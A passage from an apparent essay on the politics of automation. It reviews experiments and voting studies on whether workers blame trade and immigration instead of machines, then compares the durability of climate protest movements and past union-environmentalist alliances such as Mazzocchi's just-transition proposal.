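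The contracts also give the unions' strongest members a reason to wait. The writers' contract runs until 1 May 2030 and the actors' until 30 June 2030, and until then the unions and studios will settle most disputes over AI through meetings and arbitration. The printers made their deal in 1974, while they could still stop a newspaper from publishing. Actors can bargain again in 2030, but a strike then will hurt the studios only if they still need actors to make films and television.

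## Blame that goes elsewhere: experiments and votes on the threat of automation

Dockworkers and film actors could see the machine that threatened their work and the employer who wanted to use it, but many other workers cannot. If a factory buys robots, loses orders to a Chinese competitor and moves a production line to Mexico in the same year, then lays off 300 people, none of them can be sure which change eliminated their job. If most of them blame foreign competitors or immigrants, their anger will strengthen campaigns against trade and immigration, and a movement against automation will have fewer recruits.

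If this explanation is right, exposure to automation should push people towards candidates who attack trade and immigration, and people who learn that a machine was responsible should redirect their blame. Studies of voting support the first prediction, but experiments give much less support to the second.

### Robots and votes

The main international counts of industrial robots cover countries and industries, not towns, so researchers usually estimate a region's exposure from the industries it started with:

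*exposure = Σ sᵢ × Rᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is the share of the region's workers in industry *i* before the robots arrived, and *Rᵢ* is the number of robots per thousand workers that the industry has since added nationally. Suppose a fifth of a region's workers made cars and the rest worked in shops and hospitals. If carmakers added 50 robots per thousand workers and the other industries none, the region's exposure is 10 robots per thousand workers. A region with 2 per cent of its workers in car plants scores 1.

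Because the measure uses each region's original mix of industries, a region's later decline cannot change its score. But regions with a lot of car plants differ from others in many ways, including how much foreign competition they face. The score also cannot show which residents lost work or how those people voted.

With a measure of this kind, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that each new robot reduced employment by 5.6 jobs in American commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work. *Misattributed blame?* (Wu 2021) cites their estimate alongside the conclusion of Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) that exposure to robots had swung the 2016 presidential election towards Donald Trump. In western Europe, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated the exposure of individual voters and linked it to support for the radical right. *Automation and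 Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022) notes that they also found a significantly smaller rise in support for the radical left.

Automation seems to change votes, but the candidates who gained had not campaigned against it. Trump's senior advisers denied that automation had contributed to the decline of manufacturing. Hillary Clinton was the only major candidate in 2016 to acknowledge the problem, and by Wu's count her campaign website mentioned it six times. The voting studies cannot show what people in exposed places were thinking. Those voters may have blamed Mexico for their losses or simply wanted a change.

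### Workers at risk and hostility to foreigners

Wu used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey, to test whether the automation risk of workers' jobs predicted their views on immigration, trade agreements and offshoring. Wu matched 2,652 respondents to detailed occupations based on their own descriptions of their jobs. Each occupation had a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was that computers could take it over. The full analysis controlled for education, income, age, party, nationalism, feelings about other ethnic groups, imports in the worker's industry and the number of foreign-born people in the district.

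Among the roughly 1,800 workers with complete data, those in the most automatable jobs had about 1.6 times the odds of wanting tighter immigration limits, and about 1.4 times the odds of opposing free-trade agreements, compared with those in the least automatable jobs. Without the controls, their odds of holding either view were more than twice those of workers in the least automatable jobs, so part of the link reflects the kind of people who hold such jobs. Automation risk did not predict views on offshoring, perhaps because 70 per cent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

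Hardly anyone blamed technology. When survey respondents named the most important problem facing the country, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

Workers at risk from automation might also be at risk from imports, in which case their hostility to trade would be reasonable. To check, Wu repeated the analysis on people whose jobs face little competition from foreign producers, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Among them, automation risk still predicted opposition to both trade and immigration.

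This is good evidence that the hostility to trade does not come only from competition with imports. It is weaker evidence about immigration, because a restaurant server may compete with immigrants for work. The claim that blame is misplaced also assumes that technology was the real cause of the job losses. Wu relies partly on an estimate that productivity gains caused more than 85 per cent of American manufacturing job losses between 2000 and 2010, and trade only 13 per cent. But research by David Autor and colleagues, cited by Ladreit, found that Chinese imports raised unemployment and lowered wages in the places that competed with them. A worker who blamed trade in a town hurt by both automation and imports would be partly right.

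### Telling people that a machine did it

If people blame the wrong cause because they don't know about automation, telling them about it should shift some of the blame. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this in three experiments, reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*. Participants learned how many jobs automation threatened, and some learned about the risk to their own. According to Ladreit, the information corrected their views of the threat to American jobs. But Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that their views on immigration and trade stayed the same in all three experiments, and that they became no more supportive of retraining programmes.

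Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main reason for supporting Trump, and that people might find immigrants and foreign workers threatening in themselves. If so, many people oppose immigration for reasons other than a mistaken belief about why jobs disappear. The result is also consistent with misplaced blame that persists, in which people accept the facts about automation but keep the views they formed without them.

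The economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) instead varied the cause of job losses in newspaper-style stories about manufacturing. *Perceptions of Labor Market Trends* (2023) summarises their finding that trade shocks raised demand for import protection more than other shocks that cost the same number of jobs, and that outsourcing to a developing country raised it more than outsourcing to a developed one. Automation had a relatively small effect on demand for either protection or government transfers, according to Ladreit. Participants knew the cause in each story, so mistaken blame cannot explain why they reacted less to automation than to trade.

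Sophie Borwein and colleagues (2024) found that candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026).

Ladreit's own experiment is the most direct test of misplaced blame. In August and September 2022, 2,977 American adults read an article about a food company that was laying off a fifth of its workers. Some read a version that gave no cause, and others read one that said machines would take over part of the production. A third group read the automation version after learning that the World Bank ranks the US government among the world's most effective.

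Naming automation as the cause of the layoffs made almost no difference to policy preferences on average. Support for helping displaced workers, for taxing and regulating firms, and for restricting trade and immigration all stayed within 0.04 standard deviations of the group given no cause. Readers of the automation article worried more about American jobs in general, but not about their own. They were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to say that firms are justified in replacing people with robots, from a base of 35.7 per cent.

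People who said a robot had once taken their job, a smaller group, behaved more as the theory of misplaced blame predicts. Among participants who read no cause, they supported restricting immigration 0.42 standard deviations more than everyone else. Among participants who read about automation, the gap was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. Ladreit infers that misperceptions about the cause partly explain why robots increase hostility to trade and immigration.

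That inference is shaky. The published figures imply that the drop from 0.42 to 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be chance. Also, people who say that a robot took their job may have assumed that foreigners were behind the layoffs in the article, but they had already identified automation as the cause of their own job loss.

### Petitions on AI in three countries

Battiston and colleagues tested whether political messages about automation and AI could move people to act. They surveyed 11,418 adults (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy) between 10 October and 4 November 2024. A control group of 3,304 saw no message. The others read a statement from a fictitious politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

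The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

Without prompting, two-thirds of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, though only 24 per cent knew that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction. Sixty-four per cent wanted politicians to intervene. When offered three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement, 45 per cent said they would sign one, with 17 per cent choosing the pessimistic petition, 16 per cent the balanced one and 12 per cent the optimistic one.

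Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did. The survey's design may explain some of the gap, because the polling company would not let the researchers put the link beside the question, so it appeared only at the end. Battiston and colleagues point out that 3 per cent of American adults would still be 6.8 million signatures. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition and 36 per cent the pessimistic one.

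The statements changed opinions more than they changed willingness to act. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Said they would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not statistically significant) |

The pessimistic statement also raised by 12.1 points the share of people who mentioned job losses when explaining their answer. But it did not lead people to favour particular remedies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution, regulation of technology companies and education by similar small amounts.

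The results do not support the paper's broad subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, and a message that the future is bright, or that nobody knows, might be expected to calm people down. A campaign against job losses would use something like the pessimistic statement, which changed people's opinions but neither raised nor lowered their willingness to sign.

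The drop in willingness to sign is also less general than the abstract suggests. It was about 5 points in the United States for both the optimistic and the balanced statements, but only 1.4 to 3 points in Germany and Italy, too small to tell apart from zero. All these figures measure what people said they would do, because the researchers could not match actual signatures to the statement each person had read.

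The drop came mostly from people with no clear view of what automation would do to jobs, the ones a campaign would most need to win over. The pessimistic statement did make people over 65 more willing to sign, by 6.7 points. That could be chance, since the paper tests many subgroups, but it is interesting because most people of that age have no job to lose, and earlier protests usually lacked recruits from outside the threatened trades.

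The effect on policy views did not last. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups, though reading a few paragraphs from an invented politician is a weak substitute for a campaign. Half said they had become politically active on the subject or would do so, but mostly this meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

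The survey also ended two years ago, before many people had seen AI affect their own workplaces. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an online essay, argues that the real political backlash has not started. It cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Nobody has run these experiments in a labour market like that.

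### Sooner dates and closer threats

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Zhang tested whether people stay calm about automation because the threat seems far off. They told American adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports a sample of 2,440. Its main result is that shorter timelines did not increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment compared with the control group, but did not change policy views.

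Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found the distant date more believable. If so, the experiment partly measured trust in forecasts, and is weaker evidence of how people would react to a near threat they believed in.

Information about a person's own job has stronger effects. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent. They then showed some participants the average estimate that workers in the same occupation had given in a 2020 survey. They told half of this group that the number came from Oxford economists, and the rest that it came from people like them.

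Workers who learned that the figure was higher than their own guess wanted more redistribution. When the gap was 50 to 100 points, they wanted average income tax to be 4 percentage points higher, and their preferred basic income more than doubled. They also became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. In Hirschman's terms, they leaned towards voice over exit. An organiser would worry, though, that they also became less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election.

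A demonstration can have a similar effect. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task they perform most often. According to Battiston and colleagues, this affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that most Spanish workers thought new technology at work was a good thing. The worried minority wanted the government to slow it down, and showed little extra interest in compensation. A later experiment by Wu, which Ladreit summarises, found that reading about automation made Americans more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology, but did not change their average views on trade and immigration.

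These results show that people sometimes do turn against machines. Someone who believes that a machine threatens their own job may want it taxed, regulated or delayed. General warnings about the economy have much less effect, and they are most of what the public has heard so far.

### Misplaced blame, uncertainty or missing leaders?

Misplaced blame probably explains part of the vote for politicians who attack trade and immigration, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of a movement about automation. Zhang's participants kept their views after learning about automation, and Ladreit's readers forgave the employer more readily once they knew a machine was involved. Correcting misplaced blame would therefore not by itself produce many campaigners.

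The evidence fits better with uncertainty about who will lose. People tend to expect automation to hurt others. In a 2016 Pew survey that Wu cites, two-thirds of Americans expected that within fifty years machines would do much of the work people do now, but four-fifths of workers thought their own job would still exist. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found a similar gap in the United States and Germany, where a majority saw a major threat to total employment but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. This expectation can be reasonable, since young women as a group found other work after telephone companies automated their exchanges, and most workers of the 1960s kept or found jobs.

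Uncertainty also explains why Golin and Rauh's personal information worked when general warnings did not. It implies that opposition will grow once people know who is losing. But by then many of the losers may be out of work and, as Olson argued, hard to organise.

Politicians have also given people little to join. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Even in 2026, speeches about AI and work made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 per cent were to support and invest in AI, 21.8 per cent to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 per cent to train workers and 2.3 per cent to compensate them.

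Radical-right parties often attract workers at risk from automation, but they side with the mainstream right in promoting AI rather than presenting it as a threat to workers. Wu suggests that politicians prefer to attack globalisation partly because immigrants and foreign workers are easy to blame. The other reason Wu suggests is that a wall or a tariff sounds like a remedy, while politicians have no equally simple promise to make about a computer program.

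It is hard to tell whether the lack of leaders causes the public's passivity or results from it. Borwein and colleagues found that promises of protection from automation win less support than promises of protection from offshoring, which gives ambitious politicians a reason to campaign on offshoring instead. The pessimistic statement in the petition experiment included a leader, a diagnosis and a promise, but it did not make people more willing to sign. But both findings come from brief experiments. Unions spent decades making the shorter working day a familiar demand, and nobody has tried anything comparable with automation.

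Some politicians are now trying to restrict AI. Chueri and Törnberg find that the radical left most clearly favours restriction, while the greens are divided between regulating AI and promoting it. In October 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which give opponents a more visible target than office software does.

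As Chueri and Törnberg note, generative AI is also entering occupations that earlier automation had mostly spared. Many office workers have no union that could turn their fear of it into a demand. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?* and found that workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system was "rigged", especially if they valued their work for its purpose, company or status. The survey cannot show which belief came first. But if fear of AI leads people to distrust politics in general, campaigners will have to persuade them that governments can do something about AI.

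## Climate activism judged by the same tests

Climate campaigners began with many of the obstacles that have kept people from organising against automation. The harm is gradual, and much of it lies in the future. People who stayed at home would also benefit from a cooler planet as much as people who marched. By Olson's reasoning, almost nobody should have marched, but several million people did in September 2019. The reasons they marched, and the reasons some have stayed organised since, may show what campaigns against machines lacked.

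### From the first warnings to the school strikes

Environmental organisations existed long before mass climate protests. Campaigners founded Friends of the Earth in 1969 and Greenpeace in 1971, and about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Global warming became a public issue in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that it had already begun. The same year, two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research for governments.

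Since 1995 governments have met almost every year to negotiate over emissions. Activists have held global days of protest around these summits since the 2000s (de Moor, Uba and colleagues, 2020, *Protest for a future II*). In Australia, for example, conservation groups began an annual Walk Against Warming in 2005.

In August 2018 the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began sitting outside her country's parliament instead of going to school. Other pupils copied her, and the school strikes grew into a campaign called Fridays for Future. Its global strike in March 2019 drew more than 1.6 million people, according to *Protest for a future* (2019), a survey of marchers in 13 European cities. The German science news service idw reported that organisers and others estimated over 7 million for the strikes of 20 to 27 September. De Moor and colleagues cite 7.6 million people at more than 6,000 events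 in 185 countries. These counts are rough, with estimates for Berlin alone ranging from 100,000 to 270,000.

More disruptive groups appeared at about the same time. Extinction Rebellion, founded in Britain in 2018, blocked bridges and road junctions in London. That November the Sunrise Movement, an American youth group, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the leader of the House Democrats. Just Stop Oil began blocking British roads in 2022 to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. In March 2025 it announced it would end its street protests, saying the government had adopted its demand.

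### Eight years of strikes and shrinking crowds

The movement easily passes the five-year test, whether the count starts with the summit protests of the 2000s or with Thunberg's strike, but turnout has fallen sharply. *Die Klimabewegung ist nicht tot* (Weinz, 2024) reports that more than a million people marched in Germany on 20 September 2019, and 75,000 joined the strike there five years later. A Berlin march before the 2021 federal election drew about 20,000 people, while the equivalent march in February 2025 drew 2,000 to 3,000, by the police estimate in Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*. On 13 November 2026, tens of thousands of people protested in about 70 places across Germany, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Aufruf zum "Klimastreik"* (2026).

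The decline is uneven. Marches in four German cities on 18 April 2026 drew a total of 81,000 people, according to organisers' figures collected in We Don't Have Time's *The Loud Majority* (2026), though the police counted fewer in Berlin and Munich. In Stockholm, about 50,000 people marched that August, a few weeks before Sweden's general election, according to an organiser's figure reported in Dahlin's *Klimatmarsch i Stockholm samlar 50 000 personer* (2026). That matches the upper estimate for the city in September 2019.

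The sociologist Dana Fisher blames the decline on the pandemic and growing repression of peaceful protesters. Fisher (2026), in *What's Next for the Climate Movement?*, describes the movement as being in abeyance, a sociological term for a period when activists keep their organisations going until politics becomes more favourable. Green European Journal's *What happened to Germany's climate movement* also blames the war in Ukraine, rising living costs, the need to demonstrate against the far right, and quarrels over Gaza that split groups such as Fridays for Future.

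Repression has been heaviest in Britain. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil supporters to four or five years in prison for planning to block London's orbital motorway, though an appeal later shortened the sentences. The civil liberties group Liberty argues that newer measures, including a ban on "cumulative disruption", are silencing climate protest (Mortimer 2026, *Where Are the Climate Protests?*). If Liberty is right, the law has suppressed disruptive climate groups, though less completely than it suppressed machine-breakers. It has had less effect on legal marches, so climate activists can fall back on those, whereas croppers in 1812 had no legal way to bargain together.

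Fisher expects a revival when enough people have suffered from the climate crisis themselves. The summer of 2026 partly tested this, and the early results don't favour it. With fires burning in France, Spain and England, Buller (2026), in *Don't say climate change*, asked where the climate movement was. In October, after record heat in Austria, organisers of a strike in Vienna counted about 10,000 people (News.at, *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze*, 2026). About 30,000 had marched there in September 2019. This fits McCarthy and Zald's view that grievances alone cannot explain when movements appear. But one summer is a short test, and Stockholm's turnout was large.

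### Did the demand survive concessions?

Australia is the clearest case of the demand for climate action outlasting both a concession and its withdrawal. Climate and labour issues dominated the 2007 election, and the Labor governments that followed passed a law putting a price on carbon. A new conservative government repealed it in 2014. Protests against that government followed, and in October 2018 pupils in the Victorian town of Castlemaine began their own school strikes. In Germany, too, strikers carried on after the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the government's climate policies were insufficient. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* lists the ruling among the events that followed the protests.

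Just Stop Oil is an exception. It made a narrow demand that one government could grant, and it ended its street protests when it judged that the government had done so. The printers of 1974 had similarly asked for something that could be settled. The wider climate movement wants net zero emissions, which no single law or licence decision can achieve.

Groups can also survive by changing the issues they campaign on. Fisher reports that of the four campaigns on Sunrise's website in November 2026, two opposed immigration enforcement, one concerned elections and one concerned climate. In Thompson's account, the Luddites did something similar when they moved into the campaign for parliamentary reform. Fisher treats Sunrise's change as a sign of abeyance, which is reasonable while it keeps its climate campaign. If it dropped that campaign, the organisation would survive but would no longer pass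 the test of concessions.

### Who marched

The test of recruits must be adapted slightly, because warming has no equivalent of the handloom weavers. The school strikers presented themselves as the people with most to lose, so the closest test is whether others joined them.

De Moor and colleagues surveyed marchers in 19 cities in September 2019. To avoid choosing only people who looked approachable, one researcher selected marchers at regular intervals through the crowd and another handed them an invitation to an online questionnaire. The teams approached over 13,000 marchers and received 3,154 replies. In most countries they could not invite anyone under 15. Only 38 replies came from Mexico City, so the averages across cities are more reliable than the figures for single cities.

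In the countries surveyed in March, an average of 45 per cent of marchers were 19 or younger. By September, when the organisers asked adults to join, that share had fallen to 31 per cent and the median age had risen from 21 to 28. People aged 46 or older made up almost half of the marchers in Stockholm, Sydney, Brussels and New York. Nearly 60 per cent of marchers were female.

The movement therefore reached well beyond schoolchildren, but it had a narrower social base than its size suggests. In many of the countries, including Germany, Sweden and the United States, more than 70 per cent of adult marchers had a university degree. Most marchers agreed that protecting the environment should come first even if growth slowed and some jobs were lost. They were far more divided over whether emissions cuts should be allowed to make welfare worse. Highly educated people may find it easier than miners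 do to accept the loss of some jobs, and this has caused trouble with unions.

### What opponents of machines lacked

Six features could explain why climate activism lasted.

No company or government can pay climate protesters enough to accept a hotter planet, and no leader could promise that the others would stop marching. Dockworkers, printers and actors, by contrast, settled because an employer could offer them enough to accept a new technology.

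Having no one to offer a deal keeps a movement from ending early, but it doesn't explain how one starts. Most American workers have no union, so no employer is likely to offer them a deal over AI, yet they have not formed a movement.

**Climate activists can time protests to recurring summits.** The strikers of September 2019 timed their week of protest to a United Nations summit in New York. German organisers chose 13 November 2026 because it fell in the middle of the COP31 climate talks in Antalya, according to Fridays for Future's *Auf die Straße am 13.11.!* (2026). A fixed event gives groups in different countries the same date without central command, and it gives journalists a reason to return to the subject. Repetition may also help with voters. *Environmental protests and political behaviour*, a study of German protests, found that they affected voting more where people were exposed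 to them repeatedly.

Protests about machines have followed slumps, layoffs and the installation of particular equipment, which come at different times in different towns. The closest they have to a regular date is the expiry of a union contract, which next happens in Hollywood in 2030. The campaign for shorter hours did gain an annual occasion in May Day, which grew out of the strikes of 1886. Regular dates do not guarantee turnout, though. Climate strikes timed to UN summits drew over a million people in Germany in 2019 and tens of thousands in 2026.

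**Scientists agreed about the cause.** Thunberg told politicians to listen to "united science", and by 2019 the IPCC had been publishing assessments for almost thirty years. In every city surveyed, roughly three-quarters or more of the marchers thought a government must act on what climate scientists say even if most people object. De Moor and colleagues interpret this view as desperation, because the same people overwhelmingly preferred democracy to other systems. Marchers were divided on whether science could solve the problem, and relied on it mainly to establish that the problem existed and that governments had to respond.

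The sharpest contrast with automation is that climate organisers could quote the experts, while organisers against automation have had to argue with them. Experts disagreed about machines during the Depression, and the American commission of 1966 blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand. Economists have mostly told the public that machines eventually create enough work, and they have usually been right about national employment.

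But the scientific case had been available for three decades before the school strikes. The share of people in Germany who named climate change as a leading problem stayed at around 4 per cent from 2000 to 2018. Agreement among experts settles arguments over blame, but on its own it evidently does not lead people to protest.

**Older organisations could help new ones.** The Castlemaine pupils organised eight strikes by word of mouth, with 20 to 50 pupils at each. The Australian Youth Climate Coalition, which had more than 150,000 members, then helped them build a website and plan a campaign, and ran workshops on organising. McCarthy and Zald described the same kind of help in the campaign for Medicare.

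The evidence from Europe is weaker. *Protest for a future* found many first-time protesters in March 2019 and limited commitment to established environmental organisations. In September only 12 per cent of adults had heard about the march mainly through an organisation, against 39 per cent through social media. Opponents of machines did have strong organisations, but the AFL used the fear of machines to campaign for shorter hours and the dockworkers' union made a deal.

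**The protesters were young and had time.** In Olson's terms, each marcher's cost *c* was low. A pupil who missed a Friday lost a day of lessons, whereas a striking docker lost a day's pay and a Luddite risked death or transportation. Pupils also see each other every day, while jobless people have time but no common workplace, a problem that defeated the organisers at the Chicago unemployment office. Among young marchers whom someone had personally invited, 67 per cent had been invited by a friend. A school can also bring its pupils out together, much as a union brings out the workers on a pier.

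This advantage fades as the protesters age. Pupils leave school, and some of the most committed enter institutions. Kathrin Henneberger, whom Weinz interviewed, won a seat in the German parliament for the Greens in 2021. That may help the cause, but the movement has to recruit new fifteen-year-olds every few years, and the pandemic closed the schools where it would have recruited them.

**Anyone could join the climate marches.** Marchers need no trade, union card or victim's story, whereas a campaign to save croppers' jobs belongs to croppers. In September 2019, 24 per cent of adult marchers came alone, an unusually high share for a demonstration, and earlier research links lone marchers to protests with an open identity. The Stockholm march of 2026 involved 280 organisations, including unions and religious bodies. Even among people who think automation threatens the country's jobs, most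 expect to keep their own, and few have a reason to call themselves its victims.

An open movement can also be divided by disputes over other causes, as the splits over Gaza showed. The high proportion of graduates among climate activists suggests that a movement open to everyone can still appeal to some groups more than others.

Three of these features look hardest for a campaign against automation to copy: agreement among experts, the lack of anyone who could end the dispute by settling, and a way of taking part that is easy enough for millions. There were always enough organisations, and campaigners could create a calendar of events.

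### What the marches changed in Germany

The best evidence on effects comes from German elections. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, measured how many people from each county took part in nearly 4,000 protests, based on unusual flows of mobile phones to protest sites on protest days. They compared how the Green Party's vote share changed from one election to the next in counties with more and fewer protesters.

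A county whose participation was one standard deviation higher saw the Greens gain an extra 0.76 percentage points. The party's average share in the earlier elections was 15.4 per cent, so the protests were associated with about 5 per cent more Green votes. (The paper gives this as 0.5 per cent, which appears to be a slip.)

Counties with greener parents might produce both more protesters and more Green voters, so Fabel and colleagues also used rain on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike. The rain kept some pupils at home for reasons unrelated to politics. Caprettini and Voth used clay soil in a similar way. The rain method gave a smaller estimate of 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.85. A simpler version gave 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

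In a separate poll of 76,563 people, local protests were linked to intending to vote Green only among parents living with children. Fabel and colleagues take this as a sign that pupils persuaded their parents, which they call reverse transmission. Higher protest participation was also associated with more climate posts by Green members of parliament and 9 per cent more coverage in local newspapers. The protests moved votes from other parties to the Greens but did not clearly raise turnout.

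Public attention changed far more than votes did. The share of Germans who named environmental protection among the country's most pressing issues rose from about 10 per cent to almost 60 per cent during 2019. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) report in *From Streets to Ballots* that protests also increased web searches and press coverage in both the United States and Europe.

Germany's Greens won 20.5 per cent of the country's vote in the 2019 European election but then lost ground, Terra Daily reported. They joined a coalition government in 2021, and in 2024 a young activist told DW that its policies had left her whole generation behind. Hohmann writes in *The German Environmental Movement in Transition* that climate barely featured in the 2025 federal campaign and that the party lost three points.

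### Emissions, technology and elections

Even a lasting movement may have had little to do with the fall in emissions in some countries. The IPCC's 2022 assessment found that the unit cost of solar energy fell by 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019, and that of wind by 55 per cent. Most of that decline came before Thunberg's first strike. A utility that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest option would build it without climate protests.

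Campaigners can reply that technology became cheap partly because governments subsidised it early on, under pressure from environmental parties. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, for example, came from a coalition that included the Greens. But little of the credit for those subsidies would then go to the strikes of 2019, and most would go to decades of party politics and lobbying.

Elections can also undo what campaigners win. Australia lost its carbon price after a change of government. In the United States, Fisher expects the Trump administration to keep blocking clean energy and supporting fossil fuels despite the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 midterms. Verso's *Where is the U.S. climate movement?* describes a widespread sense that the movement has fallen into disarray or even disappeared while the administration dismantles environmental policy. On 12 November, young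 Sunrise activists were in the office of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, almost exactly eight years after the group occupied Pelosi's.

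## Jobs against a shared danger: unions and environmentalists

Most climate marchers were prepared to see some jobs lost, and unions represent the people who hold those jobs. Unions and environmentalists have dealt with each other since the 1970s, and their relationship is the closest precedent for a coalition between people who defend jobs and people who warn of a general danger. Their task was harder in one respect than it would be with AI, because closing a coal mine destroys miners' jobs. Slowing AI would protect many workers, though others would lose work, including those who build data centres.

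Unions and environmentalists have cooperated more often than the phrase "jobs versus the environment" suggests. *They Reach an Audience We Do Not*, a dissertation on the United States from 1970 to 1985, finds that unions and the main environmental organisations worked together throughout the period. In Canada, according to Montrie's *What Is Labour's Stake?* (2024), the most dedicated environmentalists in the labour movement came from unions of car, steel, mining, chemical and oil workers.

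### Mazzocchi's Superfund for Workers

Tony Mazzocchi, a leader of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, started out in a cosmetics plant on Long Island, where he saw what toxic substances did to workers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Hall of Honor Inductee*. His biographer Les Leopold writes in Common Dreams (2023) that by the 1970s Mazzocchi expected labour and environmentalists to come into conflict, because his members made poisons and the country would eventually have to stop making some of them. He feared that demagogues would turn the displaced workers against the environmental movement.

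After the Second World War, the GI Bill paid Mazzocchi a living wage while he learned to repair dentures. Drawing on that experience, he proposed the same support for anyone who lost a job because of an environmental rule. He called it the Superfund for Workers, after the federal Superfund for cleaning up toxic sites.

In *Understanding the Conflict Between Jobs and the Environment* (1993), which the New Liberation News Service circulated, the union asked why the government had a fund to clean up contaminated dirt but none for the workers laid off from a chemical plant in Marshall, Illinois. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forced the plant's owner, Velsicol, to suspend US sales of two pesticides. Velsicol soon closed the plant and laid off all its hourly workers. The EPA ordered more than $10 million of cleanup work. Many of the workers were too young to retire and could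 not find comparable jobs.

The union wanted displaced workers to receive full wages and benefits until they found a comparable job, and full tuition if they chose to study. It estimated the cost at $40,000 a year per worker, or $40 billion a year for a million workers, though it expected taxes and savings on other programmes to offset part of that. Federal retraining reached only 9 per cent of the displaced workers who qualified for it.

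The union conceded that, by EPA figures through the early 1980s, environmental rules had eliminated fewer than 2,000 jobs. About a million experienced workers a year lost their jobs during that decade. But a company could close a plant for any reason, so workers had to take threats to close seriously. On this argument, a guarantee would be useful even if few people claimed it, because it would make the threats less frightening.

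Leopold renamed the idea "just transition" in a 1995 speech in Duluth, Minnesota. Brian Kohler, a Canadian trade unionist, then spread it through the labour movements of Canada and Europe and eventually into the Paris climate agreement. Many American unions were unenthusiastic. The United Mine Workers called it a "golden funeral", and Leopold admits that most workers preferred their existing jobs to an unfunded programme. Even Mazzocchi's colleagues balked at the cost, and he accepted a four-year limit on payments. By Leopold's account, the mineworkers now support the idea.

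### A tannery town changes sides

*Labor and the Environmental Movement* (Obach 2004) begins with a local dispute that ended in an alliance. In the early 1980s, Sandy Fonda and a small environmental group, the Rainbow Alliance, pressed regulators to act against polluting tanneries in Fulton County, New York. The owners said that paying for a new landfill and cleaner waste water would ruin them. Bill Towne, the local official of the garment and textile workers' union, doubted their wilder claims but joined them in fighting the rules to save as many members' jobs as he could. At one press conference he slammed the door in Fonda's face. The owners and the union won, and the river kept its lower water quality standard.

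Friends in a statewide network of unions and environmental groups kept urging the two to talk, and in 1989 both agreed to speak at a workshop. A year later both happened to join the board of the local community college, where they took the same side over its funding. They then campaigned together against the North American Free Trade Agreement. When the state proposed a higher standard for the river in the mid-1990s, the tanneries again predicted ruin. This time, at a public hearing, Towne read out the owners' private statement from ten years earlier that they could meet the higher standard later. The union backed the environmentalists, and workers began reporting violations through Towne to Fonda's group.

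Obach concludes that interests alone do not determine who allies with whom. Groups that work on many issues find partners more easily. "Coalition brokers", people who can talk to both sides, also help, as do leaders who know and trust each other. He thinks differences in class culture are only a minor barrier. Fulton County was a fairly easy test, though, because the tanneries had exaggerated the danger to jobs. Towne gave up much less by changing sides than a coal miners' leader would.

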